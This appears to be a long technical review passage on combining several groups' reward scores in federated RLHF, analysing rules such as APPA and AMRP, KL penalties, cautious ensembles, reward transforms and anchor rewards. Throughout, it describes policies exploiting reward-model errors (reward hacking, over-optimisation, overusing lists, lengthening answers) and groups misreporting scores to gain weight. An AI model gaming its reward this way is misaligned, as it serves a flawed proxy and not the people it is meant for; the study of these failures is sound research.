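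APPA therefore shares a weakness of averaging. If the group with the most weight mistakenly gives a response a high score, that score can outweigh every other group's dislike. The per-rollout minimum would prevent this. APPA's small variance term can even give more influence to groups that score a response highly. For example, when two groups with equal weights score a response 0.9 and 0.3, the first has 57 per cent of the influence. APPA protects a group only through its weight, which depends on the group's past average and not on how much it dislikes the current response.

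The division by N also makes the raw combined reward hard to interpret. If two groups score a response 0.72 and 0.68, and their histories match those scores, the adaptive formula gives 0.35 and the plain average gives 0.70. The logged reward would double when the server switched to averaging, although the policy had not changed. Srewa and colleagues rescale each batch of rewards to a standard spread before the PPO update, so the jump has little effect on the policy. But if they add the KL penalty before rescaling, the penalty has about N times as much weight relative to the scores under the adaptive formula as under plain averaging.

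### What the fairness index measures

To decide when to switch, the server computes the fairness index described earlier for the groups' scores on each question, then averages the results. The index is 1 / (1 + CoV²), where CoV is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It equals 1 when all groups give the same score, however low, so five scores of 0.1 count as fairer than four of 0.9 and one of 0.6.

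Srewa and colleagues set the index to 1 whenever the scores have no spread, even if they are all zero. A policy that wrote only unreadable answers would earn zero from every group and so get a perfect fairness score. The index does not measure quality, and it means little without the average and lowest scores beside it.

The level and scale of the scores also affect the index. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.997, while scores of 0.2 and 0.1, with the same gap, give 0.90. One of the reward formulas in APPA adds 1 to the cosine similarity between the policy's shares and the group's, then halves the result. This turns cosines of 0.2 and 0.6 into 0.6 and 0.8, which raises the index from 0.80 to 0.98. An earlier version by Srewa and colleagues used the unconverted cosine and a threshold of 0.9. When the task was to estimate shares, the model already exceeded that threshold on three of the six rewards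 before PPO training, so the adaptive formula may never have switched on for those rewards.

The threshold determines how much inequality APPA tolerates. In the earlier survey example, with three countries at 80 per cent yes and two at 20, the average reward is highest at an estimate of 80 per cent and the minimum reward is highest at 50. If APPA is treated as a weighted average, its weights would balance at about 52 per cent. But the index there is above 0.99, so the server returns to averaging, which pushes the estimate up until the index drops below 0.99, at about 57 per cent. If every question were like this one, the estimate should stay near 57 per cent, with scores of about 0.77 in the three countries and 0.63 in the two. In the experiments with estimated shares for countries, the index ended above 0.999, which suggests that the predicted opinions conflicted much less than in this example.

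### When a low score stays low

Srewa and colleagues call the rule self-correcting because a group's weight falls once its scores improve. The correction works only if extra weight can improve those scores. The researchers did not test a group whose reward model was faulty or impossible to satisfy, so the risk described here is an inference from the formula.

If four groups have histories of 0.8 and a fifth is stuck at 0.5, the fifth gets 83 per cent of the weight. At 0.2, it would get 99 per cent. A score could get stuck because no answer meets the reward model's criteria. For example, PluralLLM predicts a group's opinions from a small sample of its answers, and if the prediction changes with the sample, no single estimate can match it every time.

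A reward model that gives every response exactly 0.2 does not affect which response gets the higher combined reward. But if it has 99 per cent of the weight, even slight noise in its scores matters. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the average score from the other four groups varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise changes the combined reward about twenty times as much as the other four groups' scores do.

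The outcome may be worse if the score does rise. When the fifth group's reward model has an exploitable error, such as overrating a certain phrase, the extra weight makes the policy more likely to exploit it. The group's recorded scores then improve and its weight falls, just as if the policy had started to serve the group. A reward model that scores every response 0.2 too high also harms its own group, because the group's weight relative to the others falls by a factor of 7.4.

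Under APPA, a group can also gain influence by falsely lowering all its scores by the same amount, which would not help it under the average. If a group subtracts 0.2 from all its scores, every response's average falls equally, so the same response still has the highest average. Under APPA, the same deduction eventually multiplies the group's relative weight by 7.4 without changing how it ranks the responses. Weighting in the opposite direction doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources* (2021) gives more weight to participants whose data the model fits well, and warns that a participant could dominate training by reporting a falsely good fit.

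The closest experiment on the feedback risk comes from federated image classification. *FedPCA* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that give extra weight to participants the model serves badly. Some participants had unusual images, which the model could learn if they got more weight, and others had wrong labels, which it should not have learned. Both kinds produced large errors, so extra weight meant for the participants with unusual images also went to those with wrong labels.

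In one test, 40 per cent of participants had wrong labels on 80 per cent of their images. Plain averaging reached 59 per cent accuracy on the harder type of image and 71 per cent overall. Two of the four fairness methods did far worse. One reached 48 per cent on the harder type and 59 per cent overall, and the other reached 41 and 53 per cent. The other two methods beat plain averaging. One of these, the method closest to APPA, weights participants by their error and reached 65 per cent on the harder type and 75 per cent overall. Extra weight can therefore reduce accuracy when some of the data is bad, but it does not always do so. *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) had already identified a conflict between treating participants fairly and resisting poisoned data.

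Evidence from language models also suggests that giving a criterion more weight does not always raise its score. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), giving one quality criterion three times the weight of the other two failed to improve it in a Llama model, although one comparison used only 38 valid outputs. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that adaptive weights generally beat fixed ones, but brought little improvement in two models whose accuracy fell whenever their answers became shorter.

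*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) shows that protecting the worst-off group can mean concentrating on the group with the noisiest data. It proposes minimising the largest regret instead, where regret is the gap between a group's score and the best score it could achieve. In an example with two groups, this reduces the largest regret from 0.21 to 0.03. *JudgePanel* (2026) adjusts each reward's weight according to how far that reward is from a preset target, which is simpler but requires someone to choose the targets.

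With either method, a reward model that never scores above 0.2 need not keep gaining weight once it reaches 0.2. Neither method resolves a real conflict between groups, because each group could reach its best score if the policy served that group alone. Nor can either method correct a reward model that the policy has fooled. *MetaRubric* (2026) sets its weights using a round of grading separate from the training reward. If the server did this for groups, fooling a reward model would no longer lower the group's weight, provided the separate judge did not make the same mistake.

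### Using three signals instead of one

Yuan and colleagues, whose maths experiment showed format and length rewards crowding out accuracy, propose a rule called adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP). It calculates three quantities for each reward i:

shortfall:  S_i = softplus(5 · (μ̄ − μ_i))

volatility:  V_i = 1 + σ_i / μ_i

progress:  P_i = softplus(−5 · Δ_i)

Here softplus(x) is log(1 + exp(x)), μ_i and σ_i are moving estimates of reward i's mean and standard deviation, μ̄ is the average of the means, and Δ_i is the latest change in μ_i. The constants are those from the maths experiment. Each reward's weight is proportional to S_i · V_i · P_i, so a reward gains weight if it is lower than the others, varies a lot relative to its mean, or has stopped improving.

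Under fixed weights, the accuracy reward fell to 0.090 while the format and length rewards averaged about 0.94. At those values, the shortfall signal for accuracy is 13 times as large as for either of the others. If all three are yes-or-no rewards, the volatility signal for accuracy is 3.3 times as large. The mean of a yes-or-no reward determines its standard deviation, so volatility is then mostly a second measure of a low score. If progress were equal across the three rewards, accuracy would get about 96 per cent of the weight.

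Yuan and colleagues compared AMRP with two simpler adaptive rules, one favouring rewards with low scores and the other favouring rewards that had recently improved. The table shows percentages for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three sets of test problems.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
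| More for low scorers | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| More for improving rewards | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP was the only rule in the table that left accuracy above the untrained model's. It also had the highest result on its worst criterion of the three, so it ranks first under an egalitarian target. If the criteria are valued equally, the rule for improving rewards ranks first, and AMRP ranks below even fixed weights.

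Giving rewards more weight just because their scores were low had inconsistent results. With GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, it reduced accuracy from 52.5 to 43.0 per cent. With PPO, the algorithm that APPA uses, accuracy rose from 54.3 to 55.7 per cent, but format compliance fell from 53.5 to 2.4. Format compliance should then have received most of the weight, yet it did not recover. AMRP did better with both algorithms, reaching 57.2 per cent accuracy with GDPO and 57.8 with PPO.

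The size of AMRP's advantage is uncertain because each result comes from a single run. Its 60.7 per cent was the best of all the settings that Yuan and colleagues tried. Halving the strength of the volatility signal gave the worst result, 54.5 per cent, slightly below the untrained model. Removing the signal entirely gave 56.3 per cent, which is odd and could be chance. Many of the differences came from one test set with 30 distinct problems, where each problem is worth more than three points. Even the worst setting scored well above fixed weights and the rule favouring low scorers under the same training algorithm.

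### From accuracy to groups

The maths results show that adaptive weights can improve performance on a neglected reward when the reward is accurate and the policy can earn it. Both conditions held for the accuracy reward, because the researchers had the correct answers and the untrained model already solved more than half the problems. A group's score may meet neither condition. Yuan and colleagues warn that AMRP does not check whether the rewards are valid.

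A faulty group reward model could also produce scores that are low, erratic and slow to improve, and AMRP would give it extra weight for all three. But AMRP responds less strongly to a low score than APPA does. Suppose four groups average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a fifth averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If none of the averages is changing, AMRP gives the fifth group 54 per cent of the weight, compared with 93 per cent under APPA. APPA would therefore help the fifth group faster if it really is neglected, but would also increase the error's effect on the policy if the group's reward model is wrong.

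## Limiting exploitation during training

Every combination rule leaves the policy some errors to exploit, so developers also try to limit how much the policy can gain from them. They can keep the policy close to the starting model, discount uncertain scores, make very high scores count for less, or credit a response for one reward only if it also earns another. Researchers have mostly tested these measures on a single reward, or on rewards for different qualities of an answer, so their effect when the rewards come from different groups is largely inferred.

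### Limiting how far the policy moves

If training fully optimises an objective with a KL penalty, the final probability of a response y is proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where r is the combined reward and β the weight of the penalty. Suppose the combined reward for a response is 0.3 too high. At β = 0.1, the response becomes about 20 times as likely, relative to the others, as it should be. At β = 0.3, it becomes only 2.7 times as likely. But the stronger penalty holds back a real improvement of 0.3 just as much. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors, and a policy ought to move away from the starting model where the gain is certain.

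A KL penalty can also fail completely if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls very quickly with their size, from heavy-tailed ones. Loosening the penalty can make the optimal policy more and more useful when errors are light-tailed, but when they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the starting model.

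A policy can gain more reward from overrated responses even as its KL penalty shrinks. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of a response being overrated by more than t points is 1/t². Responses overrated by more than 10,000 points then occur once in 100 million. A policy that produces them 1 per cent of the time gains at least 100 points of average reward at a KL divergence of only 0.13. A policy that produces responses overrated by a million points 0.1 per cent of the time gains at least 1,000 points at a KL divergence of 0.02.

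Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, but they warn that future rewards may be different. With several groups, one reward model with heavy-tailed errors is enough to let errors raise the average or the max without limit. The min is safer because it is never higher than the score from the model with the lightest-tailed errors. The scores in *APPA* cannot exceed 1, which rules out unlimited gains but not ordinary over-optimisation.

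A single KL limit for the whole policy is harder to justify when the reward models differ in quality. Suppose the real approval of two groups follows the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning, d · (a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Let a be 1 for both groups and b be 0.4 for a group with a good reward model and 0.7 for a group with a weak one. At a KL divergence of 20, the first group's approval is near its peak, with a gain of 1.79, while the second group's is 0.22 below where it started. At a divergence of 2.4, the second group's approval is near its peak gain of 1.07, but the first group's has risen by only 1.28. The values of a and b are invented, and the curve comes from policies trained on one reward.

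The KL divergence is also an average over prompts. If the policy is unchanged on 95 per cent of prompts but has a divergence of 40 on the 5 per cent that matter most to a small group, the average is only 2. A stricter limit on those prompts would help, but the server would need a way to identify them.

Early stopping raises the same difficulty, since the groups' real approval may peak at different times and somebody has to decide which group's decline should end the run. The decline is hard to detect even with one group. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, which studies a method that trains the policy directly on preference pairs, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) warn against using the loss on held-out pairs to decide when to stop, because that loss is only loosely related to the quality of the model's output.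 A stopping point chosen with a gold model may also come too late. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out a second source of over-optimisation, the gap between the labels and what people actually want. For instance, raters may choose answers that only appear to match their intentions.

### Discounting uncertain scores

A more selective measure is to lower the reward where the reward model is probably wrong. Coste and colleagues tested the two cautious ensemble scores mentioned earlier. The worst-case score is the minimum of the members' scores, and the other is

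variance-penalised score = mean of the scores − λ · variance of the scores

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. In their main experiments, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They trained five proxy reward models of 44 million parameters on these labels and optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them. In one version they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate the disagreement among human raters.

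Under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones (the abstract gives 70). Neither cautious score led to over-optimisation, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

PPO was harder to control. The cautious scores reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20 per cent when it trained on the variance-penalised score. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was exploiting responses that only some of the models overrated.

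Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. Ensembles helped, especially when their members were pretrained separately. 3-billion-parameter reward models chose among summaries, and a larger reward model compared each chosen summary with the starting model's. It rated the chosen summary higher 85.3 per cent of the time when a single model made the choice, 87.3 per cent for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90 per cent for one with separate pretraining. But averaging the members' scores usually worked about as well as more cautious ways of combining them, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

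The ensembles also missed errors that all their members shared. Besides the overuse of lists described earlier, Eisenstein and colleagues found that summaries doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. When they trained for factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. Every member rewarded these changes, so a penalty on disagreement could not have prevented them. This probably happened because the policy moved far from the training data, to responses where all the models were wrong in the same direction. Pretraining the members separately would not help a small group whose few examples are misleading, because every member would still learn from them.

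With several groups, the penalty should apply to disagreement within each group's ensemble, since disagreement between groups may reflect their values. The following example has two groups with three reward models each:

| Response | Group 1's models | Group 2's models | Average | Variance across all six | Average variance within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.88, 0.90, 0.92 | 0.28, 0.30, 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.090 | 0.0003 |
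| D | 0.35, 0.55, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.55, 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

The groups clearly disagree about response C, but each group's own models barely differ on it. It is unclear what either group thinks of response D. If λ is 1 and the server penalises the variance across all six models, C scores 0.51 and D scores 0.52, so training favours D. If the server penalises each group's variance separately, C scores 0.60 and D still scores 0.52. If the target is the groups' average approval, the pooled penalty therefore leads training to favour the worse and less certain response because the groups have different values.

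An organisation that wants to avoid divisive answers could still apply the penalties within groups and then take the minimum across groups. C would then score 0.30 and D 0.52. The preference for D would come from a stated choice about fairness and would not depend on λ, which is meant to deal with error. Each group can subtract its own penalty before reporting its score, so it still sends the server only one number per rollout.

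Zhang and colleagues, whose error bound appeared earlier, argue that penalising every response separately can be too cautious. Suppose two reward models fit the data equally well. One scores responses X and Y at 1 and 0.4, the other scores them at 0.4 and 1, and both score response Z at 0.5. X and Y each have a worst-case score of 0.4, so Z ranks highest by that measure. But a policy that uses X and Y equally often averages 0.7 under either model. Zhang and colleagues therefore judge the whole policy by the single plausible reward function that gives it the lowest score. They also subtract the score that the same function gives to a set of acceptable reference answers, so that general pessimism does not stop the policy from improving.

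Other researchers build caution into the reward model or the policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) starts with an ordinary reward model, samples several responses to each prompt and selects among them by score. It then trains the reward model to score the selected responses lower while still fitting the human preferences. This training targets the responses that optimisation is likely to find. Each group could use the method with its own data.

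Barla and colleagues train without a reward model. They split the preference data into separate subsets, train a policy on each, and combine the policies so that a response is likely only if every policy gives it a reasonably high probability. In a simplified setting with finitely many prompts and responses, they prove that the combined policy performs comparably to any policy that the data cover well. The method also outperformed ordinary direct preference training in models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

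Federated data already come in separate subsets, one per group, but with one policy per group, this method would suppress any response that was unlikely under even one group's policy, treating a difference in values as uncertainty. Splitting the data within each group avoids this, but a group with 100 comparisons would then have only 20 for each of five policies. Coste and colleagues trained every ensemble member on all the data because training on less made the reward models worse.

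The latest comparisons still find some over-optimisation. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trains a reward model with several specialised components and then merges them into one network. Policies trained on it generally reached higher gold scores than policies trained on ensembles of four models, but their scores still declined after peaking. The reward models were also weak. In one test with a 1.1-billion-parameter base model, the best one picked the more helpful answer in only 57.6 per cent of pairs.

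*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested defences against reward hacking on prompts unlike those in the reward models' training data. Two existing defences each failed under one of the two optimisation methods, PPO and best-of-n sampling. Combining a strong reward model with a weaker one that scored separate qualities helped under PPO, but did worse than a strong model alone under best-of-n. One group's poor reward model could make a combined reward worse in the same way, and it may have to score many unfamiliar prompts if the server draws them mostly from other groups' interests.

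### Making high scores count for less

Exploited errors often show up as very high scores, so another option is to reduce the reward for improving a response that is already good enough. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the reward r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r_ref is the score of a reference response that counts as good enough. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference, so u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. u rises almost as fast as r when r is well below r_ref, and levels off soon after r exceeds r_ref.

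Suppose one response would beat the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent. With a KL penalty of weight 1, training on r multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10 compared with the starting model, while training on u multiplies it by only 1.01. People would hardly notice the difference between two responses this good, and the reward model probably cannot measure it reliably.

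Wang and colleagues combine several rewards by adding their transformed scores. If the judgements of a response are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good by every measure. For example, one response might beat the reference 90 per cent of the time on each of two measures, while another does so 45 per cent of the time on one and 99 per cent on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but training on the transformed sum multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by 1.8.

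They tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. For each quality separately, the transformed reward gave better results than the raw reward at every KL distance, and the policy relied less on lists and stock advice to consult a professional. When they combined the two qualities, the transformed sum beat the best weighted sum of raw rewards, with the largest gains at large KL distances, where reward hacking was worst. Setting the reference level to zero for every prompt made the results worse than with the raw reward.

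The transformation limits how much one group's mistaken reward model can add to the combined reward. Once a response reaches that group's reference level, an overestimate can add at most log 2, about 0.69. By comparison, the combined reward drops by 2.36 if the response falls from another group's reference level to three points below it. An overestimate can still count almost in full while the score is well below the reference, and the transformation applies equally to false and true high scores.

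The choice of reference levels affects fairness between groups. Wang and colleagues explain that a lower reference for one reward makes it level off sooner, so training concentrates on the others. A group could therefore gain influence by claiming that only exceptional answers are good enough. Wang and colleagues set the level for helpfulness using samples from the starting model, and chose the 85th percentile when training on helpfulness alone. If every group's level were set this way, a group that the starting model serves badly would also get the lowest standard.

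A simple cap on the survey scores in *APPA* has a similar effect, although those scores do not come from a Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier example, with three countries at 80 per cent yes and two at 20, the average score is highest at an estimate of 80 per cent. Capping each country's score at 0.8 moves the best estimate to 60 per cent. A cap of 0.7 moves it to 50 per cent, and with a cap of 0.6 any estimate from 40 to 60 per cent earns the maximum. A cap can therefore lead the policy to compromise between countries, but the level of the cap also determines which compromise it reaches.

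Moskovitz and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, turn the sufficient level into a constraint. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one learned reward model. The developers first train several policies without a KL penalty and compare the proxy score with a gold model's score to find where improvement stops. They take the most cautious of these points as the threshold θ. The final policy then stays as close as possible to the starting model while reaching θ:

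minimise over π:  KL(π ‖ π_ref)  subject to  E[r] ≥ θ

An adjustable weight on the reward rises while the score is below the threshold θ and falls while it is above. Raising the score past θ brings no benefit, because it would only increase the KL divergence.

With several groups, each would need its own threshold. Wang and colleagues point out that finding such thresholds requires access to the true reward, which for a group means fresh answers from its members. The thresholds may also conflict. In the survey example, no estimate gives all five countries a score of 0.75, because the first three need an estimate of at least 55 per cent and the other two need one of at most 45 per cent. The weights of the groups below their thresholds would then keep rising, much as an adaptive rule keeps adding weight to a score that isn't improving.

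Constraints can also come too late. In the experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues used an adapted version of this method, and reducing the weight on brevity to zero did not restore the model's reasoning.

### Giving one reward priority

The alternative that Li and colleagues propose is to choose one trusted reward, called the anchor, and let it control the credit for all the others. If R* is the anchor and R_k are the other rewards, the combined reward is

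R* · (1 + Σ λ_k · R_k) / (1 + Σ λ_k)

where the λ_k are positive weights. With correctness as the anchor, brevity as the second reward and a λ of 1, a correct but long answer earns the half point mentioned earlier. A response that satisfies only the easier reward earns no more than a complete failure, so training never favours it. In their theoretical model, Li and colleagues prove that the policy then settles on the primary-favouring behaviour from any starting point, provided that attempts at the primary reward sometimes succeed.

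The results were much better than with averaging. With the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B reached a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.220 for averaging and 0.634 for training on correctness alone. Its responses were 44 per cent shorter than with correctness-only training. When the second reward favoured negative answers, the same model scored 0.632 and gave negative answers about as rarely as with correctness-only training. In the programming task, it was as accurate as with correctness-only training, and its programs ran slightly faster.

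Li and colleagues choose the anchor with a drift test. They train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measure how far each copy has moved:

drift = KL(trained copy ‖ starting model) / average response length

The test estimates how far each reward moves the policy from the starting model on 256 held-out prompts, and selects the reward that causes the least drift. Drift is divided by response length so that a policy that writes nine tokens can be compared with one that writes hundreds. The idea is that an exploitable reward pulls the policy towards behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, such as always giving the same negative answer. In the maths experiments, the easier rewards caused between 2.8 and 23 times as much drift as correctness, so the test selected correctness every time.

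The direction of the KL divergence can change what the drift test chooses. The test uses responses from the trained copy, so it picks up new behaviour that responses from the starting model seldom include. When Li and colleagues measured the divergence on the starting model's responses instead, brevity appeared to move the 4-billion-parameter model less than correctness did (0.15 against 0.68), so the test would have chosen brevity.

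Low drift, even in the right direction, does not prove that a reward is valid, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A broken reward model that gave every response the same score would cause no drift, so the test would select it. Their second rewards were also artificial, with known shortcuts, which may have made the choice unusually easy.

When groups have equal standing, there is no obvious anchor, and choosing one gives that group priority. For example, one response might score 0.2 with group 1 and 0.9 with group 2, while another scores 0.6 and 0.1. If group 1 is the anchor and λ is 1, the combined rewards are 0.19 and 0.33, so training favours the second response. If group 2 is the anchor, they are 0.54 and 0.08, so training favours the first.

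The drift test is not a fair way to make that decision, because it would give priority to the group that least needs it. If the starting model already answers as group 1 would like, training on group 1's scores will change little. A group that the starting model serves badly will cause more drift even if its reward model is perfect, because the policy has more to learn.

A better anchor might be a requirement that every group accepts, such as factual accuracy or, in the survey task, predicted shares that add up to 100 per cent. Giving the groups' combined score only to answers that meet this requirement would stop the policy from earning approval with false or unreadable answers. The policy could still exploit errors in a group's reward model with answers that pass the check, and the developers would still need a rule for combining the groups' scores.

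## What federated experiments show about detection

To detect exploitation, developers need a measure of quality that does not depend on the training reward. Neither of the two federated RLHF studies by Srewa and colleagues, from 2025 and 2026, includes such a measure, but their results contain some warning signs. Experiments on two other federated methods, FedBis and FedBiscuit, used an outside judge but did not test a policy trained on combined scores.

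### The survey experiments

Both studies start with supervised fine-tuning and then train the policy with PPO on multiple-choice survey questions. The policy either estimates the share of a group that would choose each option or ranks the options by popularity. Each answer is a line of numbers or letters, limited to 42 tokens in the 2025 paper and 60 in *APPA*.

| | 2025 paper | *APPA* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
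| Surveys | Global Attitudes | Global Attitudes and OpinionQA, a set of US surveys |
| Groups | Countries | Countries, or US demographic groups |
| Models | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-0.6B |
| Rules | Average, max, min, adaptive | Average, min, adaptive |
| Rewards for shares | Wasserstein, cosine, KL and the three ranking rewards | Jensen–Shannon for countries, Wasserstein for US groups |
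| Rewards for rankings | Kendall, Borda, exact match | Borda |

The Wasserstein measure is how far the shares would have to move along the answer scale to match. Cosine similarity compares the proportions between the shares, and the KL and Jensen–Shannon measures compare the shares as probability distributions. Kendall's score counts the pairs of options in the right order and subtracts those in the wrong order. The Borda score gives points only for options in exactly the right position, with more points for higher positions.

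*APPA* reports end-of-training results on a held-out fifth of the questions. For each policy, it gives the average of the groups' scores and the worst-group score.

### One predictor for training and testing

Both studies use PluralLLM to provide the training reward and the standard for the final scores. In *APPA*, Srewa and colleagues call its predictions a proxy "ground truth" and use them because many real answers are missing.

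Held-out questions therefore cannot show whether the policy has exploited PluralLLM's errors. Suppose PluralLLM understates one country's religious conservatism by ten percentage points on every question about religion. A policy that learns this error will repeat it on the held-out questions and get a perfect score, while a policy that gives the country's real shares will score lower. The held-out score would rise as the policy moved away from what people in that country think.

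The held-out questions can still show whether the policy has merely memorised its training questions. They can also show whether some groups lose while others gain, at least as measured by PluralLLM.

### When the worst-off group loses

The clearest losses are in *APPA*'s ranking task. Each cell gives the average Borda score, then the worst-group score.

| Model and groups | Before PPO | Average | Min | Adaptive |
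|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, countries | 0.339 / 0.329 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Llama, countries | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Qwen, countries | 0.360 / 0.351 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| Gemma, US groups | 0.471 / 0.318 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| Llama, US groups | 0.402 / 0.253 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
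| Qwen, US groups | 0.366 / 0.239 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

When Llama was trained on the average of the countries' scores, that average rose from 0.461 to 0.526, but the worst-group score fell from 0.450 to 0.417. This is a warning sign that gains in some countries outweighed losses in another. It does not prove reward hacking, because training succeeded if the target is the average. If the target is the worst-off group's approval, the policy ended up worse than it started, assuming PluralLLM's predictions are roughly right.

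Training Llama on the minimum group reward lowered both scores, to 0.451 and 0.431. One possible reason is that the server takes the minimum for each answer, which differs from the worst-group score. The training reward could therefore have risen while both reported scores fell, which would be over-optimisation. Alternatively, PPO may have failed to raise the training reward. Checking which happened would require the average of the per-answer minimums, which the results table does not include.

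The adaptive rule did not always protect the worst-off group either. Among US groups, the worst-group score fell slightly for Gemma and Qwen under all three rules. Most of these falls are under 0.01, and the table gives one value per setting with no measure of spread, so they could easily be due to chance. Llama's fall of 0.033 under averaging and Qwen's of 0.029 are less likely to be due to chance, but those experiments also need repeating.

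How serious a loss looks also depends on the comparison. The abstract of *APPA* reports that the adaptive rule improves worst-group alignment by up to 28 per cent over averaging. That figure comes from Gemma's results for countries, where the worst-group score was 0.461 with the adaptive rule and 0.359 with averaging. Gemma had scored 0.434 before any fine-tuning, so the adaptive rule improved on the original model by only about 6 per cent. Averaging left the worst-group score well below the original model's, mainly because supervised fine-tuning on majority answers had already lowered it to 0.329.

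Charts of selected groups can miss such losses. Srewa and colleagues plot eight countries for each policy and report that none did worse under the adaptive rule than under the original model. For Gemma's estimates of shares, those eight countries score between 0.88 and 0.89. Across all countries, the average is 0.861 and the lowest score is 0.843, so the chart leaves out the worst-served country. The chart of US groups also leaves out the worst-served group, since its lowest score for Gemma is 0.88 and the worst-group score in the table is 0.842.

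### How hard the policies were pushed

Over-optimisation appears only after a policy's reward has risen a long way, and there are signs that these policies had not reached that point. Training on the groups' average reward, if it had fully succeeded, would usually produce the highest average. Across two surveys, two tasks and three models, it did so in only one of twelve comparisons, for Gemma's rankings with US groups.

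Qwen's estimates of countries' shares are an extreme case. Training on the average slightly lowered the average score, from 0.730 to 0.726, but training on the minimum raised the average score to 0.810. When trained on the average, PPO therefore missed a policy that scored much higher on it. This makes the rules hard to compare, because a difference between two policies may reflect how well PPO worked in each run. It also means that the absence of obvious hacking is weak evidence that longer or more effective training would avoid it.

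The groups may also have disagreed too little for the choice of rule to do much harm. In the 2025 paper, one set of policies received a reward only if the shares they estimated put the options in exactly the group's order. These policies matched a group's order about 28 per cent of the time, yet their fairness index for exact matches was 1.00. With scores of 0 or 1, the index for a question equals the proportion of groups that match. An index of 1.00 therefore means that when a policy matched one country's predicted order, it matched nearly every other country's too. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the survey data may make it relatively easy to align a model with several groups.

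In *APPA*, the Jensen–Shannon fairness index for countries' shares was 0.9995, 0.9994 and 0.9993 for the three models under the min, and 0.9695, 0.9694 and 0.9693 under averaging. The difference is exactly 0.03 each time, although the models' scores differed widely and nothing in the formula would produce a constant gap. Until someone explains it, the index is poor evidence that averaging treated the countries less equally.

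### When one measure rises and another falls

The 2025 paper scores each policy on several measures, including ones it was not trained on. This allows a limited check of whether the policy exploits the reward formula, even though every measure still relies on PluralLLM.

When policies estimated shares but trained on a ranking reward, their shares became less accurate by the cosine measure. Average cosine similarity fell from 0.82 before PPO to between 0.70 and 0.74 after training with the average or min of the ranking rewards. With the exact-match reward, the policies still became better at ordering the options, and Kendall's score rose from 0.28 to 0.37 under the min and to 0.42 under averaging.

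This can happen because the ranking reward depends only on the order of the shares. Suppose a group's shares are 45, 35, 15 and 5 per cent. A policy that answers 85, 10, 4 and 1 has the right order and earns the full ranking reward, but its cosine similarity to the group's shares is only 0.84. Correcting the exaggerated first share would not increase the ranking reward, so training on that reward does not encourage it.

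If the target is accurate shares, as the prompt for this task implies, the policies did worse than the model they started from. This is the strongest warning sign in either study, but it isn't proof, partly because other measures did not all agree. The KL distance from PluralLLM's predictions worsened from 0.40 to between 0.48 and 0.70 in the runs with averaging or the min. The Wasserstein distance was 0.10 before PPO and between 0.06 and 0.10 afterwards, so by that measure the shares stayed as accurate or improved. If PluralLLM's predictions are wrong, a fall in cosine similarity also might not harm the people in the groups.

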